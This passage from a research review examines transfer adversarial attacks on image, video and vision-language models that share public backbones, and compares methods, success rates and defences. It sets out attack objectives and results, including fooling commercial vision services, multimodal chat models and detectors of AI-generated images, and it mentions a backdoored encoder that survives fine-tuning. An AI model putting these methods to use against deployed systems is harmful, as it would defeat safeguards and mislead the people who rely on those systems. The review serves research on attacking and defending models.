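More recent research has tended to study a change of task or a change of architecture, but not both together. Lei and colleagues' 2026 attack, for instance, requires no queries and no knowledge of the new task, but in most of its tests the attacker has the target's encoder. Their results also support making a separate perturbation for each image, as TREMBA and TES do. When they replaced their generator with a single perturbation for all images, average targeted success on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.98% to 34.94%.

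*From Pretrain to Pain* (2025) attacks models built on public video networks, again without knowledge of the task. It includes a theorem on how far the surrogate's updates to a perturbation deviate from the target's once the owner has fine-tuned the backbone. Fine-tuning alters the gradient, so a perturbation computed only on the public network may no longer suit the target's decision boundaries. TES uses queries to correct this error.

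The experiments on TES, TREMBA, EigenBA and SQBA with ImageNet classes use only convolutional networks. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) observes that the success of transfer attacks depends heavily on how similar the two architectures are, and often drops between convolutional networks and vision transformers. VGG16 and ResNet-50 differ in depth and in their use of shortcuts, but both build their features from small local filters. A transformer compares distant parts of an image from its first layer, so its gradient may be a worse guide to a convolutional target than the ResNet-50's was, and an attacker would probably need more queries to compensate.

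## Crossing architectures without querying the target

An attacker who does not query the target before the final attempt cannot correct a poor gradient. In the 2022 experiments, when the surrogate had the wrong architecture, the success rate of these attacks fell to almost zero for targeted attacks and by about half for untargeted ones. Other researchers have had better results with untargeted attacks, even when the surrogate and the target share neither architecture nor training data.

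### An attacker who has only ImageNet

*CDTA* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the attacker can't query the target and doesn't know its weights, architecture, training data or classes. Its Cross-Domain Transfer-Based Attack (CDTA) needs only the image to alter and a feature extractor that the attacker has trained on ImageNet.

An ImageNet classifier learns whatever separates its 1,000 classes, and other tasks may depend on different features. The researchers therefore train the extractor by contrastive learning, which uses no labels. They start from an existing method, SimSiam, which makes two random variants $x_1$ and $x_2$ of each photograph by cropping, flipping and blurring it. The extractor $h$ learns to give both variants similar features. With a small extra network $p$ on top of it, training maximises

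$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(p(h(x_1)),\, h(x_2)) + \cos(p(h(x_2)),\, h(x_1))\big],$$

treating the second item in each pair as a constant.

They change SimSiam in two ways. They drop the variants that alter colour, such as turning a picture grey, because they think these unbalance the network's use of shape and texture. During training they also filter out each picture's high frequencies, which carry the fine detail, so the network has to rely on broad structure.

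The attack changes the image by $\delta$ to maximise

$$\sum_{l}\frac{\|h_l(x+\delta)-h_l(x)\|_2}{\|h_l(x)\|_2}\;-\;\frac{h(x)^\top h(x+\delta)}{\|h(x)\|_2\,\|h(x+\delta)\|_2},$$

where $h_l$ is the output of layer $l$. The first part measures how far the features have moved at several depths, relative to their original size, so a layer with large values doesn't dominate. The second part is lowest when the final features still point in their original direction. The attacker takes repeated sign steps, as in PGD, but randomly crops, pads or resizes the image before computing each gradient and blurs each step to keep the perturbation smooth.

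Li, Wu and colleagues used a ResNet-50 extractor against 16 convolutional networks, four for each of four tasks, with a budget of 16/255. They trained every target from scratch, so none had inherited anything from ImageNet. The table gives the untargeted success rates, with the best earlier attack in brackets:

| Task | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-161 | Inception-v3 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | 86.0% (78.1%) | 87.0% (75.7%) | 75.4% (69.0%) | 86.8% (76.4%) |
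| Flowers | 15.8% (17.3%) | 24.8% (18.6%) | 30.6% (23.7%) | 40.0% (29.0%) |
| Birds | 91.2% (58.5%) | 92.3% (60.5%) | 54.9% (49.5%) | 88.2% (61.5%) |
| Food | 94.5% (86.4%) | 94.1% (87.9%) | 93.8% (88.7%) | 94.6% (96.2%) |

The task affected the attack's success more than the architecture did. ResNet-34 is the target architecture most similar to the attacker's ResNet-50, but it was no easier to fool than DenseNet-161, and on flowers it was the hardest target. Perhaps the flower models rely on overall colour, which a change of 16 steps out of 255 barely affects, but the paper doesn't test this.

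Some of these rates may be due to fragile targets, since the paper doesn't report the targets' accuracy on clean images or under random noise. The researchers also chose the number of attack steps by looking at results on these same 16 targets, which an attacker with no feedback couldn't do.

The advantage of Li, Wu and colleagues' extractor must come from the colour change, the removal of fine detail, or both, which they did not test separately. Training without labels does not explain it, because a plain SimSiam network, also trained without labels, did worse than an ordinary ImageNet classifier on all 16 targets. The attack succeeded on 82% of bird pictures and 94% of food pictures with their extractor, about 65% and 79% with the classifier, and 18% and 41% with plain SimSiam. The attack procedure also helps. MI-FGSM, which repeats FGSM with momentum, fooled the bird models only 18% of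 the time with an ordinary ImageNet classifier as the surrogate.

One of the baselines, *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022), was tested on targets that are probably closer to fine-tuned models. It trains a generator to disturb the middle-layer features of an ImageNet network, then uses the generator to attack classifiers of bird, car and aircraft types. These targets were 87% to 94% accurate on fairly small datasets of similar-looking classes, which suggests they started from ImageNet weights. With one of the surrogates and a budget of 10/255, a version of the attack cut their average accuracy from 90.85% to 40.65%, while PGD left it at 84.30%. Accuracy fell to about 21% for targets with a ResNet-50 backbone and to about 50% for those with either of two other backbones.

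### Transformers and convolutional networks on the same task

All these targets were convolutional. In *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains*, Li, Domico and colleagues (2023) compared families of architecture using six networks pre-trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, ResNet-152, a vision transformer (ViT), and three that they call hybrids (DeiT, ConViT and Swin). They adapted each network to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, made PGD examples on each adapted model at a budget of 4/255, and tested them on the other five. They used only images that all six models classified correctly, so that ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as successful attacks.

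They call these models fine-tuned, but they trained only a new last layer and left the backbones frozen. The surrogate and target also shared classes and training images for the new task, so this attacker knows much more than the one in CDTA.

For each model, they combined its five success rates as a source into one score, the square root of the sum of their squares, and did the same for its five rates as a target. They then normalised the scores. On CIFAR-100, these were:

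| Model | Score as source | Score as target |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| Hybrids (average) | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| ResNets (average) | 0.59 | 0.96 |

Adversarial examples made on the ViT transferred best, and the ViT was also the hardest model to fool. The ResNets were the weakest sources and the easiest targets. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 but much weaker on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. The ViT's resistance may not hold at a larger perturbation budget, because many model pairs reached 100% transfer at 8/255.

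These scores mix same-family and cross-family pairs, but they allow a rough estimate of the gap between the two. The paper doesn't define the normalisation, though dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ would put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, which fits the values. A ResNet with a score of 0.96 would then have five squared fooling rates that add up to about 4.6 out of 5. Even if four of the sources fooled it every time, the fifth must have fooled it about 78% of the time. The ViT's examples therefore fooled the ResNets nearly as well as another ResNet's did.

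In the other direction, a score of 0.30 means that attacks on the ViT typically succeed about 30% of the time. Examples made on ResNets probably succeed less often, since transfer fell as the source became more like a convolutional network. The success rate of a ResNet's examples would then be roughly 50 percentage points or more lower against the ViT than against the other ResNet. The test included only one ViT, so there is no transfer between ViTs to compare.

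Li, Domico and colleagues conclude that transformers should be the default choice for defending against transfer attacks, but the evidence that the architecture itself is responsible is weaker than this suggests. DeiT has no convolutions and as many parameters as the ViT, and they count it as a hybrid only because it learned from a convolutional teacher. It was still a weaker source of attacks and an easier target than the ViT, so training must matter too. The ViT also has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes such mismatches as a common problem in early work, which often compared large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. In more controlled tests, convolutional networks matched or beat transformers against strong gradient attacks.

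### Models that all learned from ImageNet

Most of the recent evidence comes from models with the same training images and the same 1,000 classes, the kind of benchmark that Inkawhich and colleagues criticised. The survey by Wang, Ge and colleagues allows a comparison under fixed conditions, with a budget of 16/255. These are average untargeted success rates, leaving out the surrogate itself:

| Surrogate and attack | Convolutional targets | Transformer targets |
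|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% |
| ResNet-50, OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| ViT, TGR | 68.9% | 68.5% |

OPS applies random transformations and perturbations while it computes the gradient. It closes most of the gap between convolutional and transformer targets without using a transformer, so the poor transfer of MI-FGSM is largely a weakness of the attack. TGR, which evens out extreme gradients inside a transformer, works equally well against both. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (2025) reports a similar result: examples made on a ViT succeed 84.7% of the time on transformers and 83.8% on convolutional networks. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) also finds that attacks transfer much more easily from a ViT to Inception-v3 than from Inception-v3 to a ViT.

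Targeted attacks can also cross architectures without queries if the surrogate's classes include the one the attacker wants. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran such attacks for 300 steps in their survey. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, L2T, which searches for the most useful image transformations at each step, produced the chosen label on 80.5% of images for VGG-16, 84.3% for Swin and 41.5% for ViT. SU, a method designed for targeted attacks, reached 0.9% on the same ViT. The near-zero targeted results of 2022 may therefore be partly due to a weaker attack with half the budget. But the targets in that work also had different classes from the surrogate, which the survey doesn't test. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests this case, using a picture of the desired class to guide a generator trained only on ImageNet, so the attacker doesn't need a matching label.

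### Ensembles of surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can make one perturbation that fools several surrogates at once, usually by averaging their outputs or losses. In the survey, replacing the single ResNet-50 surrogate with four convolutional networks raised MI-FGSM's success rate on the ViT from 14.5% to 32.2%, but OPS reached 90.6% with one surrogate.

The mix of surrogates matters at least as much as the number. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, introduced NAMEA, which computes two kinds of gradient for each image. One comes from the image as it is. For the other, NAMEA first covers the parts that the surrogate relies on most with random noise, so that this gradient reflects the rest of the picture. It then adds the two together. They tested it on ImageNet models with different sets of three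 surrogates, at a budget of 8/255:

| Surrogates | Success on transformers | Success on convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional | 13.4% | 41.8% |
| Two convolutional, one transformer | 28.4% | 43.3% |
| One convolutional, two transformers | 37.9% | 41.8% |
| Three transformers | 41.1% | 26.6% |

Replacing one convolutional surrogate with a transformer doubled the success rate on transformers and did not reduce it on convolutional networks. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture family should therefore use both kinds of surrogate.

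Some of the advantage of attacking models in the same architecture family comes from targets closely related to the source models. The three-transformer ensemble fooled DeiT-B, a larger version of one of its members, 54.7% of the time. It fooled PiT-B, another transformer, only 19.4% of the time, less often than it fooled the convolutional VGG16 (39.5%).

Larger ensembles did better still. With a stronger base attack, average success over 17 targets was 90.4% with six surrogates and 95.2% with eight. (One of the 17 targets was also among the eight surrogates, but leaving it out would change the average very little.)

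Zou and colleagues also used four surrogates to alter images, and sent 100 to each of three commercial services. The correct label was missing from the top five answers for 55 images at Google, 53 at Alibaba and 64 at Baidu. This test is more realistic because the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the training data. But Zou and colleagues give no failure rate for the unaltered images, and a service that names things differently might miss some of the labels anyway.

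There is less evidence on ensembles for targets with different classes. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* reports that training against an ensemble improved results by up to 4.4 points on classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) alters each surrogate to make it more useful, whereas earlier methods mostly adjusted how they combined fixed models.

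### Why examples cross, and why they fail

The CDTA results show that attacks can transfer between networks trained on different data, since CDTA's bird and food models had never learned from ImageNet. A common explanation for transfer is that networks trained on the same data learn the same features, but networks trained on different photographs probably also come to depend on some of the same features. Shared data can still help, as attacks in the deepfake tests by Mamede and colleagues worked better when the two models had the same kind of pre-training.

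*Beyond ImageNet Attack* gives some direct evidence of shared features. For a picture of a car, the averaged feature maps of an ImageNet VGG-16 and a separate car classifier highlight much the same areas. Concentrating the attack on such areas lowered the average accuracy of the bird, car and aircraft models from 51.07% to 40.65%. On four simpler tasks, including CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference with VGG-16 as the surrogate (59.94% against 59.66%).

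Attacks may fail to transfer between families because the networks rely on different parts of an image. Zou and colleagues used noise to cover the areas that mattered most to a ResNet-18. Accuracy fell by up to 30% on convolutional networks but by less than 10% on transformers. This fits the explanation, though transformers may simply cope better with missing areas. Stronger evidence comes from their attack, NAMEA, whose average success fell by 9.2 points without the gradient from the remaining areas. They attribute poor transfer to surrogates whose gradients point in very different directions, but these experiments test areas of the image rather than the angle between gradients.

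Frequency is another possible explanation. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filtered adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 and found that, for transformers, much of the damage comes from low and middle frequencies. *In Transformer We Trust?* similarly describes transformers as relying on overall shape, and convolutional networks as often relying on fine texture. A perturbation that mostly disrupts the texture a ResNet uses might therefore leave a ViT unaffected. The filtering tests support this difference between the families, but they don't measure transfer between them. CDTA would be a good attack to try on transformers, because it favours coarse structure both when training the extractor and when altering the image, but its targets didn't include any.

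The depth of the features also seems to matter. *TESSER* (2025) blocks gradients through the attention modules in a transformer's deep layers, on the grounds that these learn patterns specific to one model. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025), Wu, Tan and colleagues found that attacks on a transformer's features generally transferred better from deeper layers, though transfer dropped at the last one. The two papers are compatible if attacking deep features helps transfer but using gradients through deep attention does not.

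Their attack, dSVA, trains a generator against two transformers, each trained on ImageNet without labels by a different method. Either transformer alone was a better surrogate than one trained with labels. Li, Wu and colleagues found the opposite with plain SimSiam, so the benefit of label-free training may depend on the architecture or the training method. On classifiers for other tasks, dSVA improved on earlier generators by about 6% on average.

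The dSVA results also show that similarity between architectures can't fully explain transfer. Both surrogates were transformers, but at a budget of 10/255 the attack fooled six convolutional ImageNet networks 82% to 97% of the time, and the transformers Swin, MaxViT and PiT only 41% to 60% of the time. Convolutional networks may be easier to fool at that budget, whatever surrogate the attacker uses.

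## How much the backbone alone gives away

An attacker who has the target's backbone doesn't need adversarial examples that transfer to a different architecture. They may still not know which data the owner trained on, whether the owner changed the backbone's weights, or what head the owner added. In their January 2025 study, Arakelyan and colleagues measured how much knowing each of these details helps the attacker.

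### Changing one detail at a time

The experiments used 21 public backbones pretrained on unlabelled images, with tasks such as colouring grey pictures or solving jigsaw puzzles cut from photographs. The backbones have five architectures, from AlexNet, a convolutional network introduced in 2012, to two small vision transformers. Each backbone was used to build classifiers for four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 102 types of flower and 37 breeds of pet. The four training recipes for each dataset combined two choices, whether to train the head alone or every layer, and whether the head had one layer or three.

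This gives 16 models per backbone. Each served in turn as the target, with the other 15 as surrogates. A surrogate might differ from the target only in the dataset or match it only in the depth of the head, so comparing success rates across surrogates shows how much each mismatch weakens the attack. Over 21 backbones this makes 5,040 pairs, so the total of about 20,000 comparisons probably counts several attack settings per pair. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, and the baseline was a white-box attack on the target.

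The surrogate and the target always shared a backbone, so the results don't show what happens when the surrogate's architecture differs from the target's.

### Pushing features away from their original direction

Arakelyan and colleagues also tested an attack that needs no surrogate classifier. In this "backbone attack", the attacker runs PGD on the public backbone $g$ to maximise

$$1-\cos\big(g(\hat{x}),\, g(x)\big).$$

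The cosine is 1 when the altered image's features point in the same direction as the original's, and 0 when they are at right angles. The search has to start from a slightly randomised image because the cosine is at its maximum for the original, so the gradient there is zero.

The cosine doesn't depend on the length of the feature vector. If the original features are (3, 4), moving them to (6, 8) leaves the loss at 0, while moving them to (4, −3) raises it to 1. This suits an attack on a linear head because, biases aside, doubling every feature doesn't change the label.

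The attack uses no labels, guide image or classification head, whereas the label-blind attack of 2020 still needed the source model's ImageNet head. But the attacker can't choose which wrong label the fine-tuned model predicts.

In the reported experiments, the backbone attack beat almost all the surrogates and was nearly as successful as a white-box attack, whether or not the owner had retrained the backbone. On average, it also changed the target's output probabilities more than a white-box attack did. This is plausible because a white-box attack is only designed to make the true class less likely, while the backbone attack turns the whole feature vector as far as possible.

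### What a wrong guess costs

The attack's success fell most when the surrogate and target differed in tuning mode, with every layer trained in one and only the head in the other. A mismatch in the dataset had the second-largest effect, and the depth of the head hardly mattered.

Keeping the tuning mode secret seems to give owners little protection. When the target was fully fine-tuned, surrogate attacks did much worse, and what the attacker knew made almost no difference. Knowing the mode therefore seems to help mainly when the owner froze the backbone, because a surrogate with a frozen backbone then contains an exact copy of the target's, and a fully tuned surrogate doesn't. An attacker who is unsure can simply leave the backbone unchanged, which is ideal if the owner froze it and does little harm to the attack if the owner didn't. This may also be why the backbone attack did better than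 most surrogates.

The ranking also measures how much a wrong assumption about the tuning mode weakens an attack. Not knowing the mode weakens it less, because an attacker choosing between two modes would guess correctly half the time, or could attack surrogates of both kinds at once.

The study shows most of these results only as charts, but it gives average success rates for each backbone. These rates can overstate an attack's effect because they count every image the target misclassifies afterwards, including those it already misclassified before the attack.

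| Dataset | Five backbones trained on colouring | Other 16 backbones | Error rate of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88–90% | 48–63% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98–99% | 64–85% | 99% |
| Flowers | 25–27% | 25–50% | 99% |
| Pets | 50% | 44–50% | 97% |

On the two CIFAR datasets, the attack's very high success rates against the colouring backbones almost exactly match the error rates of a classifier that guesses, so many of these models may have been nearly useless before the attack. That can't explain the flower results, where three of the five backbones have the same success rate, 24.91%. The differences between backbones in this table are weak evidence about which is safest.

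### The backbone's weights against the full recipe

Arakelyan and colleagues claim that having the backbone's weights helps an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about the target. To test this, they trained two sets of models, one as targets and the other as surrogates. Each surrogate had the same dataset, tuning mode and head as its target and differed only in batch size, which gave it different weights. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as an attack using the matching surrogate.

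However, both sets of models came from the same backbone, a ResNet-50. The attacker who supposedly knew everything except the weights therefore had the backbone's weights, and lacked only the target's final weights. The experiment shows that the recipe adds little for an attacker who already has the backbone. It doesn't show whether the recipe or the backbone helps more on its own, and it covers only one backbone.

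Even so, the result agrees with the centroid experiment in *Headless Horseman*, where the head's weights added almost nothing. It also supports the suspicion, raised by the 2020 experiments on handwritten digits, that an attacker with a public model gains little by training it further.

### A baseline with ten queries

The claim that the backbone attack beats a "strong" black-box attack is much weaker. The baseline was the Square attack, which makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help. It is a good method, but Arakelyan and colleagues allowed it only 10 queries per image. They report in their own survey of earlier work that such attacks need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries, and the cross-architecture attack of 2022 had a limit of 2,100.

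The comparison shows that a copy of the backbone helps an attacker more than ten queries do. Thousands of queries might work better than the backbone alone, and combining the two would work better still.

### The same attack on a two-class task

In *Backbone is All You Need*, Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026) repeated the backbone attack on detectors of AI-generated images. Each detector had a frozen public transformer and a small trained head. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and they counted only images that the detector had classified correctly before the attack.

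| Attack | What the attacker has besides the backbone | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone attack | Nothing | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Attack through one trained layer | Labelled real and fake images | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| Attack through a surrogate head | The same images and CLIP's text encoder | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| White-box PGD | The whole detector | 100% | 100% | 62% |

Here the backbone attack succeeds far less often than a white-box attack. The number of classes explains much of the difference. If an attack scrambles the features so thoroughly that the classifier can only guess, its error rate will be 99% with 100 classes but only 50% with two. After the backbone attack, the scores of the CLIP and Swin detectors separated real from fake pictures about as well as chance. The attack through the surrogate head reversed the scores, so fake pictures ranked as more real than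 the real ones.

To build the surrogate head, Musso and colleagues trained two small layers on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated pictures. One layer processes image features and the other processes CLIP's features for the sentences "this image is real" and "this image is fake". Training moves each picture's features closer to those of the correct sentence, and the attack then pushes them towards those of the wrong one. The detector in this test had learned from the same data, but they report that success stayed high when the attacker had other data or few examples.

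An attacker who knows the backbone can therefore destroy information, but one who needs a particular wrong answer also has to know which direction in feature space the owner's head uses. Untargeted attacks on a two-class task have the same problem, because there is only one wrong answer.

DINOv2 resisted every attack better, including the white-box one. Musso and colleagues attribute this to smoother features, but PGD ran for only 14 steps, and a longer attack might have found more adversarial examples.

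### How tuning turns the gradient away

The study by Arakelyan and colleagues shows that full fine-tuning weakens surrogate attacks, but it doesn't explain how. *From Pretrain to Pain*, the November 2025 study of video models, describes the mechanism as gradient mismatch.

Suppose a backbone has two blocks of layers, and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the matrices of derivatives of each block's outputs with respect to its inputs. If $u$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final features, the attacker follows $u J_2 J_1$. Fine-tuning changes the derivatives to $J_1 + H_1$ and $J_2 + H_2$. With the same $u$, the attacker's error is then

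$$u(J_2+H_2)(J_1+H_1) - uJ_2J_1 = u(J_2H_1 + H_2J_1 + H_2H_1).$$

A change in one block affects the gradient that passes through all the others, so small changes can add up. For example, if each of twelve blocks turns the gradient by 5 degrees, the attacker's gradient ends up 60 degrees off when all the turns are in the same plane and direction, but only about 17 degrees off when each turn is at right angles to the others.

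With a frozen backbone, the attacker's model and the target share $J_1$ and $J_2$, and only $u$ differs because the owner's head is private. The attacker's gradient can still point the wrong way. But the backbone of a typical vision transformer turns about 150,000 pixel values into 768 features, so both gradients are combinations of the same 768 pixel patterns and can differ in far fewer ways.

The theorem gives an exact expression for the mismatch but doesn't bound its size, so it can't predict how much effectiveness an attack will lose.

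### Results on video

The experiments in *From Pretrain to Pain* give some idea of the size. The main task is to find when each action in a long video begins and ends. Three of the detectors use a frozen backbone, and the fourth, AdaTAD, tunes it. The attacker has the public version of the backbone, VideoMAE, and a budget of 8/255, but knows nothing about the task. The table gives the detectors' mean average precision, a score out of 100:

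| Attack | ActionFormer (frozen) | TriDet (frozen) | DyFaDet (frozen) | AdaTAD (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.40 | 49.85 | 49.85 | 53.17 |
| MI-FGSM on the features | 6.73 | 6.77 | 7.02 | 19.18 |
| MI-FGSM with the new losses | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 4.07 |

Under the simple attack, the tuned detector kept 36% of its score and the frozen ones kept about 14%, so tuning gave some protection. The stronger attack removed most of that protection. With another base attack, AdaTAD's score fell further, to 3.05.

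AdaTAD is a poor test of full fine-tuning, though, because it was made larger using parameter-efficient tuning, which may have left many of the backbone's original weights unchanged. It also has a different design from the other three detectors.

The new attack, TVA, adds two losses to the distance between clean and altered features. The first, a contrastive loss, compares each altered frame with the clean versions of all frames, and rises as the altered frame becomes harder to match with its original. It also compares each clean frame with all the altered frames in the same way. The second loss pushes the features of neighbouring frames apart to break up the smooth flow that video models rely on.

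Nearly all the improvement comes from the contrastive loss. Adding it alone lowered AdaTAD's score from 19.18 to 4.84, while adding the frame loss alone lowered it only to 17.91. The researchers credit the contrastive loss with reducing gradient mismatch. But it also cut ActionFormer's score from 6.73 to 0.20, although ActionFormer's backbone had not changed. Much of the gain probably comes from a generally stronger attack.

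Simple video processing offers some protection. Changes such as dropping or smoothing frames raised AdaTAD's score under attack to 24.7 and the frozen detectors' scores to between 7.6 and 10.6. An attack that accounted for these changes lowered AdaTAD's score to 18.9.

### Attention and fine detail

The backbone attack changes only the backbone's final features. Transformers offer another point of attack, because each layer computes how much each part of the image should draw on every other part. This is the attention matrix

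$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are two sets of vectors computed from the parts of the image, and $d$ is the length of each vector. In their June 2025 study, Silva and colleagues alter the image so that the new attention matrix in the last layer overlaps as little as possible with the original one. Each row of the matrix adds up to 1, so attention taken away from important parts has to go to unimportant ones.

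Which point is better to attack depends on the task the owner has built on the backbone:

| Task and measure | No attack | Attack on features | Attack on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, attack success | – | 97.9% | 86.4% |
| Captions, similarity to human ones (CIDEr) | 1.29 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Segmentation, overlap with the correct regions | 0.42 | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Depth, average error | 0.49 | 1.44 | 1.50 |

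The classification test used a budget of 2/255 and the others 8/255. Silva and colleagues explain that a classifier needs only an overall summary of the image, while the other tasks depend on relations between its parts. Attacking the summary and these relations together worked well on nearly all the tasks, so an attacker doesn't need to know which task the owner chose. The segmentation model was built on DINOv2 and attacked for 250 steps, which suggests that the resistance DINOv2 showed in the tests by Musso and colleagues does not extend to longer attacks on other tasks.

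### Encoders that the attacker does not share

The same attack nearly stopped working when the target used a different backbone. Silva and colleagues made adversarial images using a CLIP transformer, then used them to search for matching captions. When the search used the same transformer, it failed to rank a correct caption first for over 99% of images. The failure rate was 6.4% with a convolutional version of CLIP and 2.4% with ALBEF, another image-text model.

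Models that answer questions about images show a similar pattern. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA with several vision encoders trained to resist attacks. Adversarial images transferred well within a family of encoders but poorly between families, even though the language model was the same.

There are exceptions, and some are commercial products. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, images that the video attack made using SigLIP, a public encoder, changed 48.8% of Gemini-2.0-flash's correct answers on one action recognition task and 33.3% of GPT5-mini's. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) fooled closed production models with images made using several public CLIP models together. Its explanation is that the perturbations carry recognisable features of the target concept, and these should work on any model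 that represents images much as CLIP does. An ensemble of similar encoders may therefore partly substitute for the right one, though only the companies behind these models can check how closely their encoders resemble CLIP.

Attacks on an encoder do not automatically transfer to models built on it either. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) warns that researchers had barely checked whether attacks on the encoder features of SAM, a public model that outlines objects, also work on models derived from it.

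### Adapters and low-rank updates

Owners of large models often use low-rank updates, which replace a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. For a 768 by 768 matrix with $r = 8$, the owner trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

A low-rank update limits the directions in which a layer can change but not the size of the change, so a model fine-tuned this way does not necessarily stay closer to the public one or become easier to attack as a result. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) compared the features of adapted encoders with those of the originals on two kinds of medical image. Low-rank updates moved the features further than full fine-tuning did at every depth, probably because full fine-tuning used lower learning rates for the early layers, while the low-rank updates used one rate throughout. An earlier version of the analysis found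 the opposite because it compared updates of different rank on samples of different size.

That study includes no attacks, so it doesn't show that low-rank updates protect a model. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* tested such updates against attacks and found no protection. As with full fine-tuning, the learning rate and length of training probably matter more than the number of weights trained.

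Other papers on low-rank updates study different threats. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the attacker supplies an encoder that contains a hidden backdoor, which still worked 54.98% of the time after the owner trained a low-rank update with 2.54% of the parameters. In *StolenLoRA* (2025), the attacker uses queries and synthetic pictures to copy a model adapted with a low-rank update, even when the copy starts from a different backbone. Such a copy could serve as a surrogate with the right labels.

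For language models, *One Leak Away* (2025) found that weaknesses of a public base model carried over to its fine-tuned versions.

### Training the encoder to resist

If the shared backbone is the weak point, hardening only the head should help little, and the tests in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* confirm this. When the owner trained the head on adversarial images and left the encoder frozen, two attacks built using the public encoder still succeeded more than half the time on average.

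Training the whole encoder on adversarial images is more promising but can destroy the features that made it useful. Gen-AF, the defence that the same 2024 study proposes, tries to avoid this in two stages:

- The owner trains the encoder and head on adversarial images, with a learning rate 50 times lower for the encoder. An extra loss keeps the distances between images in feature space similar for clean and altered images, so that pictures of the same thing stay together.
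- The owner then changes each layer's weights slightly and measures how much the loss on adversarial images rises. The 20% of layers that matter least for robustness get further training on clean images, and the rest stay frozen.

In one comparison, the owner adapted an ImageNet encoder to STL10, and the attacker used AdvEncoder on the public version:

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
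|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 22.19% | 19.04% |
| MART | 42.79% | 42.36% |
| TRADES | 50.79% | 50.66% |
| Gen-AF | 68.69% | 62.28% |

With ordinary training, the same encoder reached 62.81% on clean images, so Gen-AF raised its accuracy. This contradicts *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, which reports that Gen-AF lowers accuracy. The paper's figure for ordinary training, 81.99%, seems to belong to another encoder, pre-trained on CIFAR-10, whose accuracy barely changed under Gen-AF (82.14%).

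Other encoders did lose accuracy. One trained on CIFAR-10 with a method called BYOL fell from 83.23% to 60.62% on STL10, but rose from 60.62% to 85.00% on 20 ImageNet classes. Adversarial training normally lowers accuracy, so gains this large suggest that the ordinary models could have been trained better.

Protection was also uneven. Against PAP, an attack on the encoder's early layers, one defended model had only 14.20% accuracy on those 20 classes, compared with 84.40% on clean images.

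The study also tested attackers who had the wrong encoder. They made adversarial images on one public encoder and used them against defended models built from others. The defended models resisted these attacks better when the two encoders were trained on different datasets than when they were trained on the same one. All the encoders were ResNet18s, so these tests varied the training method and data but not the architecture.

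All five attacks in the main tests use the same perturbation for every image, which is usually weaker than one made for each image. The attacker also worked from the public encoder and did not build a surrogate with Gen-AF. In the speech recognition tests by Nafez and colleagues, a surrogate trained with the defence recovered some of the attacks' lost success, and the same could happen here.

Later defences build on the same idea. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* combines two hardened public encoders with one that the owner trains on local data, and relies on whichever is more confident, so the attacker lacks part of the model. In *Elytra* (2025), the owner trains a low-rank update on adversarial images and adds it to a finished model like a security patch. The same study found that with ordinary adversarial training, models became more robust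 when the owner froze fewer layers. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) hardens the encoders of models that answer questions about pictures. Its method did best among those compared on attacks transferred between LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

Some owners can't retrain the encoder. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, whose SigLIP encoder is frozen, so hardening it would mean retraining the entire model. The paper proposes dithering each picture instead, which reduces the number of colour levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. Simpler processing has worked poorly against these attacks. In the Gen-AF study, AdvEncoder's success stayed above 40% under all 19 kinds of image change, including blurring and compression, even at their strongest settings.
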